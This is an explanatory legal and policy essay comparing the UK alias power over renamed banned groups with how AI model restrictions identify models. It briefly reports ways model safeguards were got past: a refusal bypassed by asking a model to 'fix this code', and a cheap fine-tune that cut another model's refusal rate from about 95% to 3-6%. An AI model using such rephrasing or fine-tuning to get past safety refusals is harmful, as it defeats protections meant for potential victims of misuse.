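The prosecution also had to show that Al-Muhajiroun still existed, since the defence said it had ceased to exist long before. The most important evidence was a conversation that police secretly recorded on 27 April 2023, after the group's founder, Bakri, had been released from prison in Lebanon. In it, Choudary explained to Bakri how he had kept the organisation going in his absence. The prosecution described Choudary as a caretaker and argued that Al-Muhajiroun had remained one organisation throughout its changes of name because its members owed allegiance to Bakri.

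Some of the evidence could support either side. In November 2021 Hussein told the undercover officer in a voice note that ITS "isn't supposed to be associating with him [Choudary] right now". He added that he was going to start an online outlet under another name. ITS might well have kept its distance from a man with a terrorism conviction whether it was a separate organisation or was Al-Muhajiroun trying to hide. The Court of Appeal considered the recording capable of being very powerful evidence against both men, and said it helped to show that Hussein knew how closely ITS was tied to Al-Muhajiroun. But Hussein made it seven months before the period when the two groups were supposed to have united, so it seems better evidence of a close relationship than of a single organisation.

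The trial judge warned the jury that "We do not have guilt by association in this country." He was speaking about Choudary's connections to people who had committed crimes, but there is a similar danger in deciding that two groups are the same, because leaders of separate organisations can admire each other, speak at each other's meetings and want the same things.

Choudary received a life sentence with a minimum term of 28 years, less time already spent in custody. Hussein received five years in prison and another year on licence, although ITS was legal in Canada. Neither man disputed that ITS and Al-Muhajiroun were the same when he applied to appeal, so the court did not have to decide how close two groups must be to count as the same. It refused both applications in March 2026. The alias order of July 2026 settled for later cases that the two groups were the same, two years after the jury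 had reached that conclusion.

That order lists ITS as another name for Al Ghurabaa. Al Ghurabaa had re-formed from Al-Muhajiroun, which had absorbed ITS. Each link may be sound, but the last group in a long enough chain can have little in common with the first. Bakri's leadership connected these groups. Developers create similar chains when they repeatedly alter and merge AI models, but those models have no common leader to connect them.

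### Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham and the end of sameness

The Syrian group Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham (HTS) poses the opposite problem, because it began as part of a banned organisation and moved away. Its predecessor, the al-Nusrah Front, was Al-Qa'ida's branch in Syria. In July 2016 its leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, then known as Abu Mohammed al-Julani, announced that the group would have no ties to any organisation abroad and would be called Jabhat Fatah al-Sham. In January 2017 it merged with several other rebel groups to form HTS. British ministers responded to each change with an alias order declaring the new name to be another name for Al-Qa'ida.

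They had good reason to distrust the announcement. Al-Qa'ida's deputy leader had publicly permitted the break before Sharaa declared it, so it looked like an agreed change of appearance. Most of the same people remained in place. A group that wants to escape a ban also has an obvious motive to say it has changed.

Ministers had treated ISIL differently in 2014, giving it its own entry after Al-Qa'ida's leaders disowned it. This may suggest that ministers accept a split when the parent group expels the offshoot, but doubt it when the offshoot says it has left. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, though, and ministers had other reasons to list ISIL separately, since it was conquering much of northern Iraq by then.

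The evidence that HTS was independent of Al-Qa'ida grew stronger. In 2018 Al-Qa'ida loyalists who had rejected the break formed a rival group, Hurras al-Din, which HTS fought and suppressed in 2020. HTS led the offensive that overthrew the Syrian government in December 2024. The following month Sharaa became Syria's president, and the new leaders announced that the country's armed factions, including HTS, would dissolve. The British Foreign Secretary met Sharaa in Damascus in July 2025, while British law still treated HTS as another name for Al-Qa'ida. Ministers revoked the alias that October.

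It is hard to date HTS's separation from Al-Qa'ida. The 2016 break is one candidate, but the fighting of 2020 is a stronger one, because a group hiding its unity with Al-Qa'ida would not usually arrest and shoot Al-Qa'ida loyalists. Neither event changed HTS's legal status, which was that of a full alias from May 2017 until the alias was removed in October 2025.

The revocation also does not show that ministers had changed their minds about whether HTS and Al-Qa'ida were the same group. The government presented it mainly as a way to work more closely with the new Syrian authorities on matters such as counter-terrorism, migration and the destruction of chemical weapons. These reasons would have applied equally if HTS had still been loyal to Al-Qa'ida in 2024 and changed sides the following spring. The Act lets ministers revoke an alias without saying whether their reason concerns the group's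 identity or wider policy.

The answer also depends on which organisation HTS is compared with. In 2018 the United States declared HTS an alias of the al-Nusrah Front, which by then was listed separately from Al-Qa'ida. That was much easier to defend, because HTS had grown directly out of al-Nusrah and kept its leader. Britain had instead made al-Nusrah an alias of Al-Qa'ida in 2013, so every later name for the group also had to be an alias of Al-Qa'ida, and the case for each one became weaker as the group moved away from Al-Qa'ida.

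A group can also give up violence without becoming a different group. In a 2008 case about the People's Mujahedin, an Iranian opposition group, the Court of Appeal held that an organisation that has decided to pursue its aims without violence is not "concerned in terrorism", even if it might return to violence one day. LCCSA's *Secretary of State for the Home Department v Lord Alton of Liverpool* (2008) summarises the ruling. Ministers no longer had grounds to ban the People's Mujahedin, although it was still the same organisation.

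Girvan treated the two questions as one when he took the IRA's ceasefire as a sign that the Real IRA was a different organisation. An alias order can cause the reverse mistake, because a successor that keeps the same people but becomes peaceful stays banned until someone reopens the matter.

### Which indicators mattered

The table lists seven indicators, besides the name, that two groups are the same. Each comes up in these cases or might be expected to. The weights are inferences from what each side argued and who won.

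| Indicator | Evidence in the cases | Apparent weight |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Most of the listed name survived in "Real IRA"; the other three groups had quite different names | Decisive for the Real IRA only |
| Leadership | Davies founded both of his groups; ITS recognised Al-Muhajiroun's leaders | Close to decisive |
| People | Many members of NS131 came from National Action | Strong support |
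| Aims | NS131 and ITS shared the aims of the banned groups | Necessary, but not enough |
| Structure | National Action divided into regional factions; HTS absorbed other rebel groups | Supporting, and easy to explain away |
| Symbols | NS131 looked like National Action | Supporting |
| Money | Neither appeal judgment discusses it | None visible |
| Continuity in time | NS131 appeared five months after the ban; ITS was once independent | Supporting, and gaps do not matter much |

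Leadership mattered most in the two trials about a group with a new name. Whom the members obey seems to matter more than who is in charge. Sharaa led the al-Nusrah Front and later HTS, so a test based only on having the same leader would always have treated them as the same group. It was better to ask whether he still answered to Al-Qa'ida.

Lists of this kind tend to leave out intention, which may have mattered more in the Davies case than anything in the table. NS131 differed from National Action in name, structure and territory, but evidence that Davies wanted to defeat the ban made those differences look like concealment. This part of the method would work poorly for AI. A company's emails might prove that it renamed a model to evade a ban, but they would not show how much of the banned model was left in the product. A company could also build on a banned model without knowing it, if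 its supplier had hidden where the weights came from.

Shared aims could never be enough to make two groups the same, because separate organisations often want the same thing. The government lists al-Muhajiroun and Islamic State as different organisations, even though both wanted a caliphate and Choudary had already gone to prison for inviting support for Islamic State. In *R v Z*, the Officials, the Provisionals and the Real IRA all wanted a united Ireland but disagreed about whether to keep killing people for it.

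Symbols are useful evidence for a prosecutor because a banned group has a reason to keep them, since its followers need to recognise it under the new name. But someone selling a banned model under a new name can remove every visible trace of the original without losing customers, as long as they are satisfied with its answers.

Money played a small part in these decisions, which is a little surprising because bank records are harder to dispute than ideology. Perhaps these groups had too little money to leave much of a financial record. Davies and Choudary ran movements that depended mostly on volunteers, meetings and online messages. A group with a payroll or a treasury might leave better financial evidence.

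The prosecution in the ITS case argued that the two groups were one during a thirteen-month period it had chosen, and did not try to prove that they had always been one.

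## What checks are there on the alias power, and has it worked?

An alias order takes effect without a vote in Parliament and rests on what a minister believes, so most of the checks on it come afterwards. Someone can ask the High Court to quash the order, or ask the minister to drop the name and appeal if the minister refuses. In either case, judges need only decide whether the minister acted lawfully in treating the two groups as the same. If there is no order, a jury has to decide for itself whether they are.

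### Challenging the minister's belief

In March 2025, officials advising the Home Secretary, Yvette Cooper, on whether to ban Palestine Action told her that she had to believe the group was concerned in terrorism and that her belief "must be reasonable", according to the High Court's *R(Ammori) v SSHD* (2026), the first of two main judgments on the ban. The alias power in section 3(6) also requires a belief, so a court would presumably expect reasonable grounds for an alias order too.

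The usual way to test such a decision is judicial review, in which a judge asks whether the decision was lawful, not whether it was the best one available. The government argued that Huda Ammori, a co-founder of Palestine Action, could not use judicial review because the Act has its own appeal route. In October 2025 the Court of Appeal disagreed. It held that the Act's route is for deciding whether a group should stay on the list, most obviously when circumstances have changed, while judicial review is for challenging the original decision to list it.

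The same division seems to apply to aliases. If ministers confused two separate groups from the start, judicial review is the natural remedy. If a group has moved away from its parent, as Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham did from Al-Qa'ida, its members could use the Act's own route. The choice matters to anyone already convicted, because someone who wins under the Act can challenge a conviction only for the period after the minister should have recognised that the ban was no longer justified.

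Ministers don't have to hear from a group before they ban it. Ammori argued that fairness required this, but both courts rejected the argument. The High Court said that ministers may not know whom to contact, and that a warning could lead a group to bring forward its plans. It also thought it odd to consult an organisation that the minister already believed to be concerned in terrorism. That last reason is weaker for an alias order, because ministers may have mistaken a lawful society for a banned group, and a short conversation might clear up the error. A court would probably still not require consultation, because the Home Office gives only a day's notice of alias orders on the ground that a warning would help the group evade them.

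### Asking the minister to drop a name

Section 4 of the *Terrorism Act 2000* originally let people apply only to have an organisation removed from the list. The 2006 changes that created the alias power also let them apply to have a name no longer treated as an alias of a listed organisation. The organisation or anyone the ban affects can apply, and the minister must decide within a period set by regulations.

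If the minister refuses, the applicant can appeal to the Proscribed Organisations Appeal Commission (POAC), a tribunal the Act created for this purpose. Section 5 (*Proscribed Organisations*, 2000) requires POAC to allow the appeal if the refusal was flawed by the standards of judicial review. Either side can then go to the Court of Appeal.

A group that appears only as an alias can almost certainly use this route to argue that it is a different group. If an order treated a Bristol discussion club's name as another name for National Action, the club could ask ministers to reverse that without asking them to lift the ban on National Action itself, a group its members might detest. The wording is slightly awkward, because "the organisation" that may apply could mean the listed one, which the club denies being. Its members could avoid the problem by applying as people affected by the ban.

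The club would find it harder to win, because it would have to show that the minister's refusal was flawed, not just that the two groups are probably different. It might also have to answer evidence it could not see. In Ammori's case, the judges considered secret material while special advocates, who are lawyers with security clearance, represented her interests. The club's name would stay banned during the appeal. The People's Mujahedin did get off the list after an appeal, in the 2008 case, but it argued that it had given up violence, not that ministers had mistaken it for another group. There seems to be no reported appeal based on mistaken identity.

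### Could a person have known?

The strictest check applies when there is no alias order. The prosecutor then has to prove to a jury, to the criminal standard, that the group is a banned one under another name, as in the trials of Alex Davies and Anjem Choudary. But the jury decides this only after the defendant has acted, which raises a question of fairness.

Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids punishing people for acts that were not crimes when they committed them. In *Kokkinakis v Greece* (1993), the European Court of Human Rights held that Article 7 also requires the law to define crimes clearly, and that courts must not extend a criminal law to a defendant's disadvantage, for instance by analogy. People must be able to tell from the wording of the law, and if necessary from how courts have interpreted it, what would make them guilty.

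The defence in *R v Z* argued that the Act failed this test because nobody reading the list could tell that it covered the Real IRA. The Court of Appeal in Northern Ireland disagreed. It accepted the Attorney General's argument that the Act's wording made the offence clear, that no member could realistically have doubted that he was liable, and that the court's ruling would remove any doubt. The judges added that governments had used the same entry against successive IRA factions for decades, so it should have been obvious to members that they were covered.

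Parts of this answer are weak. An experienced judge had read the same Act five weeks earlier and reached the opposite conclusion, so its meaning can't have been very clear. A later ruling also can't warn people about what they have already done. The history of the entry is a better reason, but it works only for a name that governments have long used for several factions. A newcomer could not have learned from any comparable history that NS131 was National Action. A teenager who joined NS131 in the summer of 2017 after seeing one of its leaflets might therefore have had an excuse, although Davies did not, because he founded both groups.

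An alias order largely solves this problem, since anyone can look up the name and the order doesn't apply to earlier acts. The remaining problem is short notice. The High Court cites an earlier ruling, *R v ABJ*, that a person can commit the offence of expressing support for a banned group without knowing that it is banned. Ministers laid the order on the Islamic Thinkers Society before Parliament on 6 July 2026. Someone who publicly praised the society on 7 July, reckless about whether this would encourage others to support it, could have committed a crime without having heard of the order.

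Ammori also argued that the offences were too vague. The High Court rejected this, finding that people could foresee how the offences would apply, with or without a lawyer. National police guidance from August 2025 distinguishes supporting the group from supporting its cause. For example, calling for the closure of Elbit Systems, the defence company that was Palestine Action's main target, does not count as supporting Palestine Action. The guidance is useful when everyone knows which group the ban covers, but it would not help someone decide whether a new group was the old one under a new name.

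### The Palestine Action judgments

Palestine Action's ban was a new listing, not an alias order, but the court case over it gives the fullest recent account of how closely judges will examine a minister's decision under section 3.

Police had counted 385 direct actions by the group since 2020. Government analysts classed three of them, at defence companies' sites in Glasgow, Kent and Bristol, as terrorism because they caused serious damage to property. Ammori did not dispute in court that the group was "concerned in terrorism". She argued that the ban was a disproportionate interference with freedom of expression and association, which Articles 10 and 11 of the Convention protect. On that issue, courts ask four questions:

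- Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a right?
- Does the measure rationally serve that aim?
- Could the government have used something less intrusive?
- Does the measure strike a fair balance between the individual and the community?

On 13 February 2026 the High Court ruled the ban unlawful, mainly on the last question. It said the group promoted its cause through crime, but that few of its actions were terrorism and prosecutors could already charge the people responsible with ordinary crimes, some of which carry life sentences. The terrorism had "not yet reached the level, scale and persistence" that would justify a ban's effects on peaceful supporters. The court also held that Cooper had departed from her own published policy by counting a ban's practical advantages for the police in its favour, because any ban would bring those. The court suspended its ruling to allow an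 appeal, so the ban stayed in force.

The Court of Appeal reversed both findings on 15 June. Its five judges assessed proportionality afresh and looked at everything the group did, not only the three attacks. They gave weight to the group's secret cells, its manual for causing damage, and signs that its campaign was escalating. They reasoned that ordinary prosecutions usually follow a crime and punish individuals, while leaving the organisation free to recruit and raise money. They accepted that the ban would deter some people from lawful pro-Palestinian protest, but considered that the threat outweighed this.

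Much of the disagreement was about how far to trust the minister. The High Court had allowed her "some latitude". The Court of Appeal thought this far too little, because she had expert advice on national security and was accountable to the public for it. It held that she was entitled to the same latitude even if her decision was borderline. The legal commentator David Allen Green, in *What the Palestine Action appeal decision tells us about terrorism law*, objects that the ruling adds broad ministerial powers to an already broad law.

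The Supreme Court gave Ammori permission to appeal, as The Jewish Chronicle's *Palestine Action founder allowed to appeal proscription in Supreme Court* (2026) reported on 30 July. Five justices heard the case in November, partly in private, and had apparently not ruled by early December.

Three points in these judgments bear on aliases, though neither court was considering one.

Campaign groups argued that judges should defer less to the minister because Parliament had examined the ban so briefly. The Court of Appeal replied that the minister's expertise did not depend on how closely Parliament had looked. On that reasoning, judges would not examine an alias order more strictly just because Parliament does not vote on it.

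A challenger would do better to argue that courts should defer less on whether one group is another under a new name. The case for deference is strongest when ministers are predicting a future threat, but this question is mostly about past events, which judges routinely decide. Secret intelligence may still be important, for instance on who takes orders from whom. Courts would have even less reason to defer on AI models, at least where independent experts could repeat the regulator's measurements.

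The judgments also suggest that an alias order needs its own proportionality assessment. The High Court treated the ban on Palestine Action as a specific decision that the minister had to justify on its facts. An alias order also restricts particular people's speech and association, so human rights law may require the minister to justify it even though section 3(6) doesn't require a new finding of danger. An order based on a listing from 2001 would be easier to challenge on this ground than one based on a listing from last year.

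The Court of Appeal came closest to discussing successor groups when it imagined an organisation that was about to dissolve, whose members planned to continue terrorism on behalf of several other organisations. The judges said that banning it would achieve little, and that this would count against a ban. The alias power would not necessarily help, because a minister might be unable to say that any of those other organisations was the old one.

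### Twenty years of Al-Muhajiroun's names

Critics of bans often complain that groups come back under another name. Al-Muhajiroun is the best test of that complaint, because ministers have used the alias power against it more often than against any other British group.

| In force | Names newly covered | Time since the previous step | Known delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2006 | Al Ghurabaa; The Saved Sect | First ban | About two years, since both names date from 2004 |
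| 14 January 2010 | Al Muhajiroun; Call to Submission; Islam4UK; Islamic Path; London School of Sharia | 3 years 6 months | The name Al Muhajiroun dates from 1996; the others are uncertain |
| 11 November 2011 | Muslims Against Crusades | 1 year 10 months | Uncertain |
| 27 June 2014 | Need4Khilafah; the Shariah Project; Islamic Dawah Association | 2 years 7 months | Uncertain |
| 7 July 2026 | Islamic Thinkers Society | 12 years | About four years from June 2022, when prosecutors say it was already the same as Al-Muhajiroun |

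The organisation's original and best-known name, Al Muhajiroun, was not listed, even as an alias, until three and a half years after the ban. When ministers added three more names in 2014, the security minister, James Brokenshire (2014), said in *Alternative names for proscribed organisation Al Muhajiroun* that the group should not be able to continue "by simply operating under alternative names". By the government's own account, it had already been doing so for eight years.

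The twelve years without a new alias partly reflect how long the authorities took to discover and prove that the Islamic Thinkers Society was connected to Al-Muhajiroun. On the prosecution's case against Choudary, Al-Muhajiroun had survived throughout. Beyond the Vote (2026) quotes a letter in which the Security Minister, Dame Angela Eagle, described the Islamic Thinkers Society as a "veil" behind which the group operated. The gap may also be a partial success for the power, if the earlier orders, together with arrests, made it too risky to launch another public front.

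Ministers have acted much faster against other groups. They made Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham and NS131 aliases about three or four months after each formed. But Eagle's letter dates The Resistance Front to 2019, about seven years before ministers made it an alias of Lashkar e Tayyaba. The government moved quickest when a group already under close watch announced its new name or used it openly.

Even three or four months would be a long time for an AI model, because anyone who downloaded the renamed copy in that time would still have it when the order came into force and could pass it on under yet another name.

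### What the convictions show

Renaming a banned group has not reliably protected the people who run it. Courts have repeatedly convicted people who carried on with a group under a new name, including leaders such as Davies and Choudary.

These convictions are weaker evidence for alias orders than they first appear. In both men's cases, the alias order came too late to cover the conduct charged, so prosecutors did not rely on it.

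The orders may still have large effects that convictions don't show. A venue can check the list before it accepts a booking, and a supporter who would have gone to one of Islam4UK's meetings may stay at home. Prosecutors may get guilty pleas because defendants have so little left to contest. These effects are plausible but hard to measure, because nobody knows what the groups would have done without the orders.

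The Palestine Action case suggests that a ban may not deter people. The officials who recommended the ban expected the heavy penalties to "deter rather than embolden individuals". Police have since arrested more than 3,000 people, according to figures given to the Supreme Court and reported by The Jewish Chronicle, including 27 outside the court on the first day of the hearing. Most of those arrested in the first months had held signs saying that they supported Palestine Action. The ban's main purpose was to weaken the group's secret cells, and the arrests don't show whether it did. These supporters deliberately kept using the banned name, and an alias power is no use against people who are not hiding. Some people who share a banned AI model might likewise post it under its original name as a protest.

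The system is also poor at identifying bans whose original reasons no longer apply. An Independent Reviewer, currently the barrister Jonathan Hall, reports to Parliament on terrorism law. According to a summary by the barrister Maya Lester (2020), *Independent Reviewer 2018 report on Terrorism Acts*, his report on 2018 raised concerns about the rule of law because nobody was reviewing existing bans, a complaint earlier reviewers had also made. Aliases make this worse, because each one extends an old finding to a new name. Unless someone applies to have a name dropped, ministers can leave it in place for years after the facts have changed, as they did with Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham.

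A growing part of the threat may fall outside the list. Hall (2026), in *The Terrorism Acts in 2024*, describes terrorism that year as marked by online inspiration, plots by people acting alone, and personal grievances. Someone who plans an attack alone after reading material online may never have joined a group under any name.

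## How do existing restrictions on AI models say which models they cover?

Ministers need alias orders because the Terrorism Act bans organisations by name. Governments that have restricted AI models, or tried to, have rarely done so by name, and have more often targeted the company or country a model comes from, measured how much someone has altered it, or asked businesses to disclose which models they use. Whether a restriction still applies after a model is renamed or trained further depends on which approach the drafters chose, and few of them seem to have considered renaming.

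### Naming the model

The clearest example of a restriction on named models is a US export licence requirement that lasted eighteen days. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched two models, Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for a limited group of institutions doing cybersecurity work. Three days later it received a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence to export either model to any country or release it to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. The term covered anyone who was not a US citizen or lawful resident, including some of Anthropic's own employees.

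Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not check every user's nationality in real time (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Lutnick seems to have wanted that. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the blogger thezvi in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, he replied "That's the point" when Anthropic's chief executive told him by phone that the company could no longer offer the model.

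The two names belonged to essentially one model. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported on launch day that Mythos 5 was Fable 5 without some of the safeguards. When someone asked Fable about subjects such as cybersecurity or biology, the safeguards passed the question to a different model, Claude Opus 4.8. People outside the company were unsure whether to count them as one model or two. Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) refers to "a single AI model" and, a few lines later, "the affected models". Lutnick listed both names. If he had named only Fable 5, somebody would have had to decide whether the restriction also covered Mythos 5, which is the kind of question an alias order settles.

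Two weeks later he treated them differently. On 26 June he let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* notes that the restrictions on Fable 5 did not change. For four days, some people could use Mythos 5 while nobody could use Fable 5, even though Mythos had fewer safeguards. The difference is understandable because the government had approved each organisation that got Mythos, whereas Fable was for anyone with an account. If an alias rule for models treated every product built on the same weights as the same in substance, officials would find it hard to draw a distinction like this one, which depended on who had access.

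The passages that lawyers and journalists have quoted from the letter imposing the restriction do not mention new versions, fine-tuned copies or derivative models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes the letter as covering "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model". The sentence that imposes the licence requirement, which thezvi reproduces, refers to "the Mythos or Fable models" without version numbers.

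The shorter phrase could cover two whole families of models, in which case a hypothetical Fable 5.1 would have needed a licence from the day it was finished. It reads more naturally as shorthand for the two models named elsewhere in the letter. Anthropic read it narrowly, telling customers in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that access to all its other models would continue.

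On the narrow reading, Anthropic could in theory have put Fable 5 back online as "Parable 1", but nobody at the company would have expected that to work. Lutnick had sent the first letter without warning and could have sent another the same evening, and thezvi thought it would be "utterly insane" for Anthropic even to dispute what the letter meant. The restriction did not need a rule on derivatives because one company held the weights and the government could write to it directly.

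An open-weight model would have been different, because people who had already downloaded it could rename or alter it without asking the developer. The letter was also an "is informed" notice, which is sent in confidence to one company to say that it now needs a licence. A second company with a copy under another name would not have received the notice. The export rules also make an exception for software that is already widely disseminated, and Harvard Law Review considered it plausible that even Anthropic could rely on this exception.

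A rebranded API raises a separate problem because it provides answers without transferring the model's weights. Suppose a homework helper sold to students in Canada had been forwarding their questions to Fable 5. The helper would clearly have been using the named model, but it is unsettled whether answering a question counts as exporting the model that answers it. Under the export regulations, giving a foreigner access inside the United States counts as an export only if it amounts to a "release" of technology, and one argument, made in the Harvard Law Review, is that a user who never sees the weights or the source code has not received one. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

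The department's best reply is probably that access makes distillation possible. The essay counters that engineers can sometimes, with a great deal of work, reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the regulations do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on 23 June, partly on the ground that access is not a release. A ban on models therefore needs to specify which acts it forbids as well as which models it covers.

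Naming two models also left out others that could do the same thing. Amazon researchers had found that Fable refused to review some code for security flaws but would help when asked to "fix this code". Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read their paper, reported that the researchers then needed several manual steps to turn the results into test scripts. The letter did not cover OpenAI's GPT-5.5, one of the other public models that Anthropic said could find the same flaws without any trick.

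According to Anthropic, the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. An alias order relies on the finding behind the original ban, so if Commerce had extended the restriction to a renamed model, it would have relied on a judgment that the company could not properly test.

Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement on 30 June. According to Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic had agreed to detect and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on how it releases "current and future models". Commerce kept the right to reimpose the requirement. Anthropic's promise about future models gave the government some influence over successors, but it is not clear how far the promise goes. Anthropic launched another model, Claude Sonnet 5, at about the same time, and *Fable 6 The Return of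 the King*, a commentary on the settlement, infers that it did so without asking anyone.

Fable 5 returned on 1 July under the same name but with stricter safeguards, which blocked the request Amazon had used in more than 99% of attempts. Some ordinary debugging requests now went to Opus 4.8 instead. A product can therefore change while its name stays the same, and a list of banned names would not distinguish the old version from the new one.

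### Naming the developer or the country

Most restrictions on Chinese AI identify models by the company that made them, which is much harder to change than a model's name. Many concern DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that released R1, a powerful open-weight model, in January 2025 and offered a free chatbot based on it.

| Measure | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Order by Italy's data protection authority, January 2025 | Handling of Italian users' data by the two Chinese companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot | Took effect immediately |
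| Direction to Australian government bodies, February 2025 | DeepSeek products, applications and web services on government systems | Mandatory from February 2025 |
| No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, US bill, February 2025 | The DeepSeek app and its successors on federal devices | Apparently not passed |
| US defence authorisation act, December 2025 | AI from DeepSeek and its parent on Defense Department systems | Law |
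| No Adversarial AI Act, US bill, June 2025 | Federal use of AI that a council lists as coming from a foreign adversary | Apparently not passed |
| Senator Josh Hawley's Decoupling America's AI Capabilities from China Act, January 2025 | Imports of AI developed in China, and exports of American AI to China | Apparently not passed |

American restrictions on private companies' use of Chinese models have made little progress. Reuters reported in November 2026 that officials had stopped short of restricting or punishing Chinese AI companies (*Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, carried by The Jerusalem Post). Any of the three bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027, when its current term ends, will lapse.

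A rule about a company may barely restrict its model, as the Italian order shows. The regulator was concerned about what the two companies did with personal data. A firm in Milan that downloaded R1 and ran it on its own computers would have sent them no data, so the order did not affect it, whatever the firm called the model. Airbnb, which uses a Chinese model called Qwen for customer service, now defends itself in the United States with the same reasoning. It told Reuters that its Chinese models run only through approved American providers, which keep the data separate.

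The Australian direction is harder to apply to a copy. If an American cloud company hosts R1 and a civil servant in Canberra uses that copy, it is unclear whether the civil servant is using a DeepSeek product. The direction was presumably aimed at the app and the website, through which data could reach China, but an official who read "products" broadly could include the weights.

The bill on government devices comes closest to dealing with renaming. It covers the DeepSeek app and any "successor application or service" from High Flyer, the Chinese investment firm behind DeepSeek, or from a company High Flyer owns. Its sponsors copied this wording almost exactly from the 2022 law that removed TikTok from federal phones. If DeepSeek relaunched its chatbot under a new name, the ban would cover it without an order from a minister.

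Like paragraph (a) of the UK's alias power, this provision covers a listed organisation operating under another name. The bill has no equivalent of the UK's test for bodies that are the same in substance. This omission is serious for models because the people who rename and alter an open-weight model usually have no connection with its developer. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had trained further to remove Chinese government censorship. Although most of R1 1776 was DeepSeek's work, the model would not count as a successor under the bill because High Flyer neither made nor provided it.

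The No Adversarial AI Act has the most in common with the Terrorism Act's list. A federal council would publish and regularly update a list of AI produced or developed by a foreign adversary, including China. Agencies would have to stop using anything on the list, with exceptions for purposes such as research. A company could get its product removed by showing that it did not come from an adversary. Because the test is where the AI came from, the council could add a renamed model as soon as it had proof of origin. Unlike the Home Secretary, the council would not need to find any danger, even to list the original model.

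Hawley's bill would have prohibited importing AI technology developed or produced in China, without using a list. Penalties could have reached twenty years in prison, so critics warned that downloading DeepSeek might become a serious crime. Renaming a model would not have avoided the ban. An altered model such as Composer 2, which is built on a Chinese model, would be a much harder case. A prosecutor could argue that the product contained AI developed in China. Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, could reply that it had developed the product itself and that nobody had imported it.

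The latest proposal leaves the same uncertainty. In November 2026 two committees of the House of Representatives recommended barring Chinese-developed models from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure and, with a narrow process for waivers, from federal systems and contract work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). A contractor that writes software with Composer 2 would want to know whether "Chinese-developed" describes the base or the finished product and, if it describes the base, how many rounds of American training would change the answer.

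Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, makes national origin even harder to define. The committees cite a joint advisory of September 2026 in which US security agencies assessed that six leading Chinese developers had distilled American models on an industrial scale. If distillation counted as descent, several of the Chinese models that Congress wants to exclude would be partly American. A sensible rule would therefore have to treat distillation separately from copying weights, or explicitly base coverage on who controls the developer.

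A government can also put a developer on a list without restricting its models. The US Commerce Department's Entity List includes Zhipu, a Chinese developer. The US standards agency called Zhipu's newest open-weight model the most capable yet released for cyber operations. The listing limits exports to Zhipu but does not stop American companies from downloading its open-weight models.

### Measuring how much a model has changed

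Some drafters have tried to define when responsibility for an altered model passes from its developer to someone else. The fullest attempt was California's Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September. It would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent those models and their derivatives from causing critical harm, such as a mass-casualty attack.

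The bill first defined a "covered model", in its initial form one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a cost of over $100 million. A "covered model derivative" was then any of the following:

- an unmodified copy of a covered model;
- a copy that someone had altered after training in some way other than fine-tuning;
- a copy that someone had fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations;
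- a copy that someone had combined with other software.

This is much broader than the successor wording in the DeepSeek bill, because it applies regardless of who made the copy or what they called it. An unaltered model under a new name is plainly a derivative. A compressed model is too, since compression alters a model without fine-tuning it. A rebranded product that wraps the model in other software would probably also qualify. A distilled model would not, because it is not a copy.

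Someone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, had made a new covered model and took on the duties of a developer. Suppose a company trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. If a customer fine-tuned it with 10^24 operations, half a percent as much, the result was a derivative, and the original developer still had to take care over it. If the customer used 4 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million, the result was the customer's own covered model. The law therefore still applied to a heavily altered version, either as a derivative or as a new covered model.

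The European Union's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a model also becomes a provider if the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out that figure, the test uses a third of a fixed threshold instead. A modifier who becomes a provider has to document only the modification.

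Most fine-tuning uses far less computing power than the EU threshold, but Composer 2 would be well above it by Cursor's account. If a quarter of the computing power behind the finished model went into the Kimi base, Cursor's further training used three times as much as the base, which is nine times the threshold.

Both thresholds determine who should be responsible for a model, and it would be a mistake to use them to decide whether a ban still applies. In California and the EU, crossing the threshold brings duties, so nobody gains much by crossing it on purpose. If crossing it freed a model from a ban, a company with enough money could escape the ban by paying for extra training that need not make the model any safer.

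Computing power is also a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. According to Bot Mutiny, the House committees report that the safeguards on Zhipu's newest model refused roughly 95% of harmful requests, but only 3% to 6% after a modification that cost an estimated $4,400. That is a trivial amount of training by the standards of either law, but a large change to anyone worried about misuse. This error may do little harm in a ban, because a slightly altered model stays covered. It would matter in the opposite case, where long training on, say, legal documents could take a model outside the ban without changing its dangerous abilities.

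Proportional thresholds can also fail when several developers modify a model in turn. If four developers each add a quarter of the computing power used to make the version they received, none of them reaches a one-third threshold. But the total grows to about 2.4 times the original, so the four together have contributed more than the original developer. A rule could deal with this by always measuring from the original model, but the last developer would then need reliable records from everyone before it.

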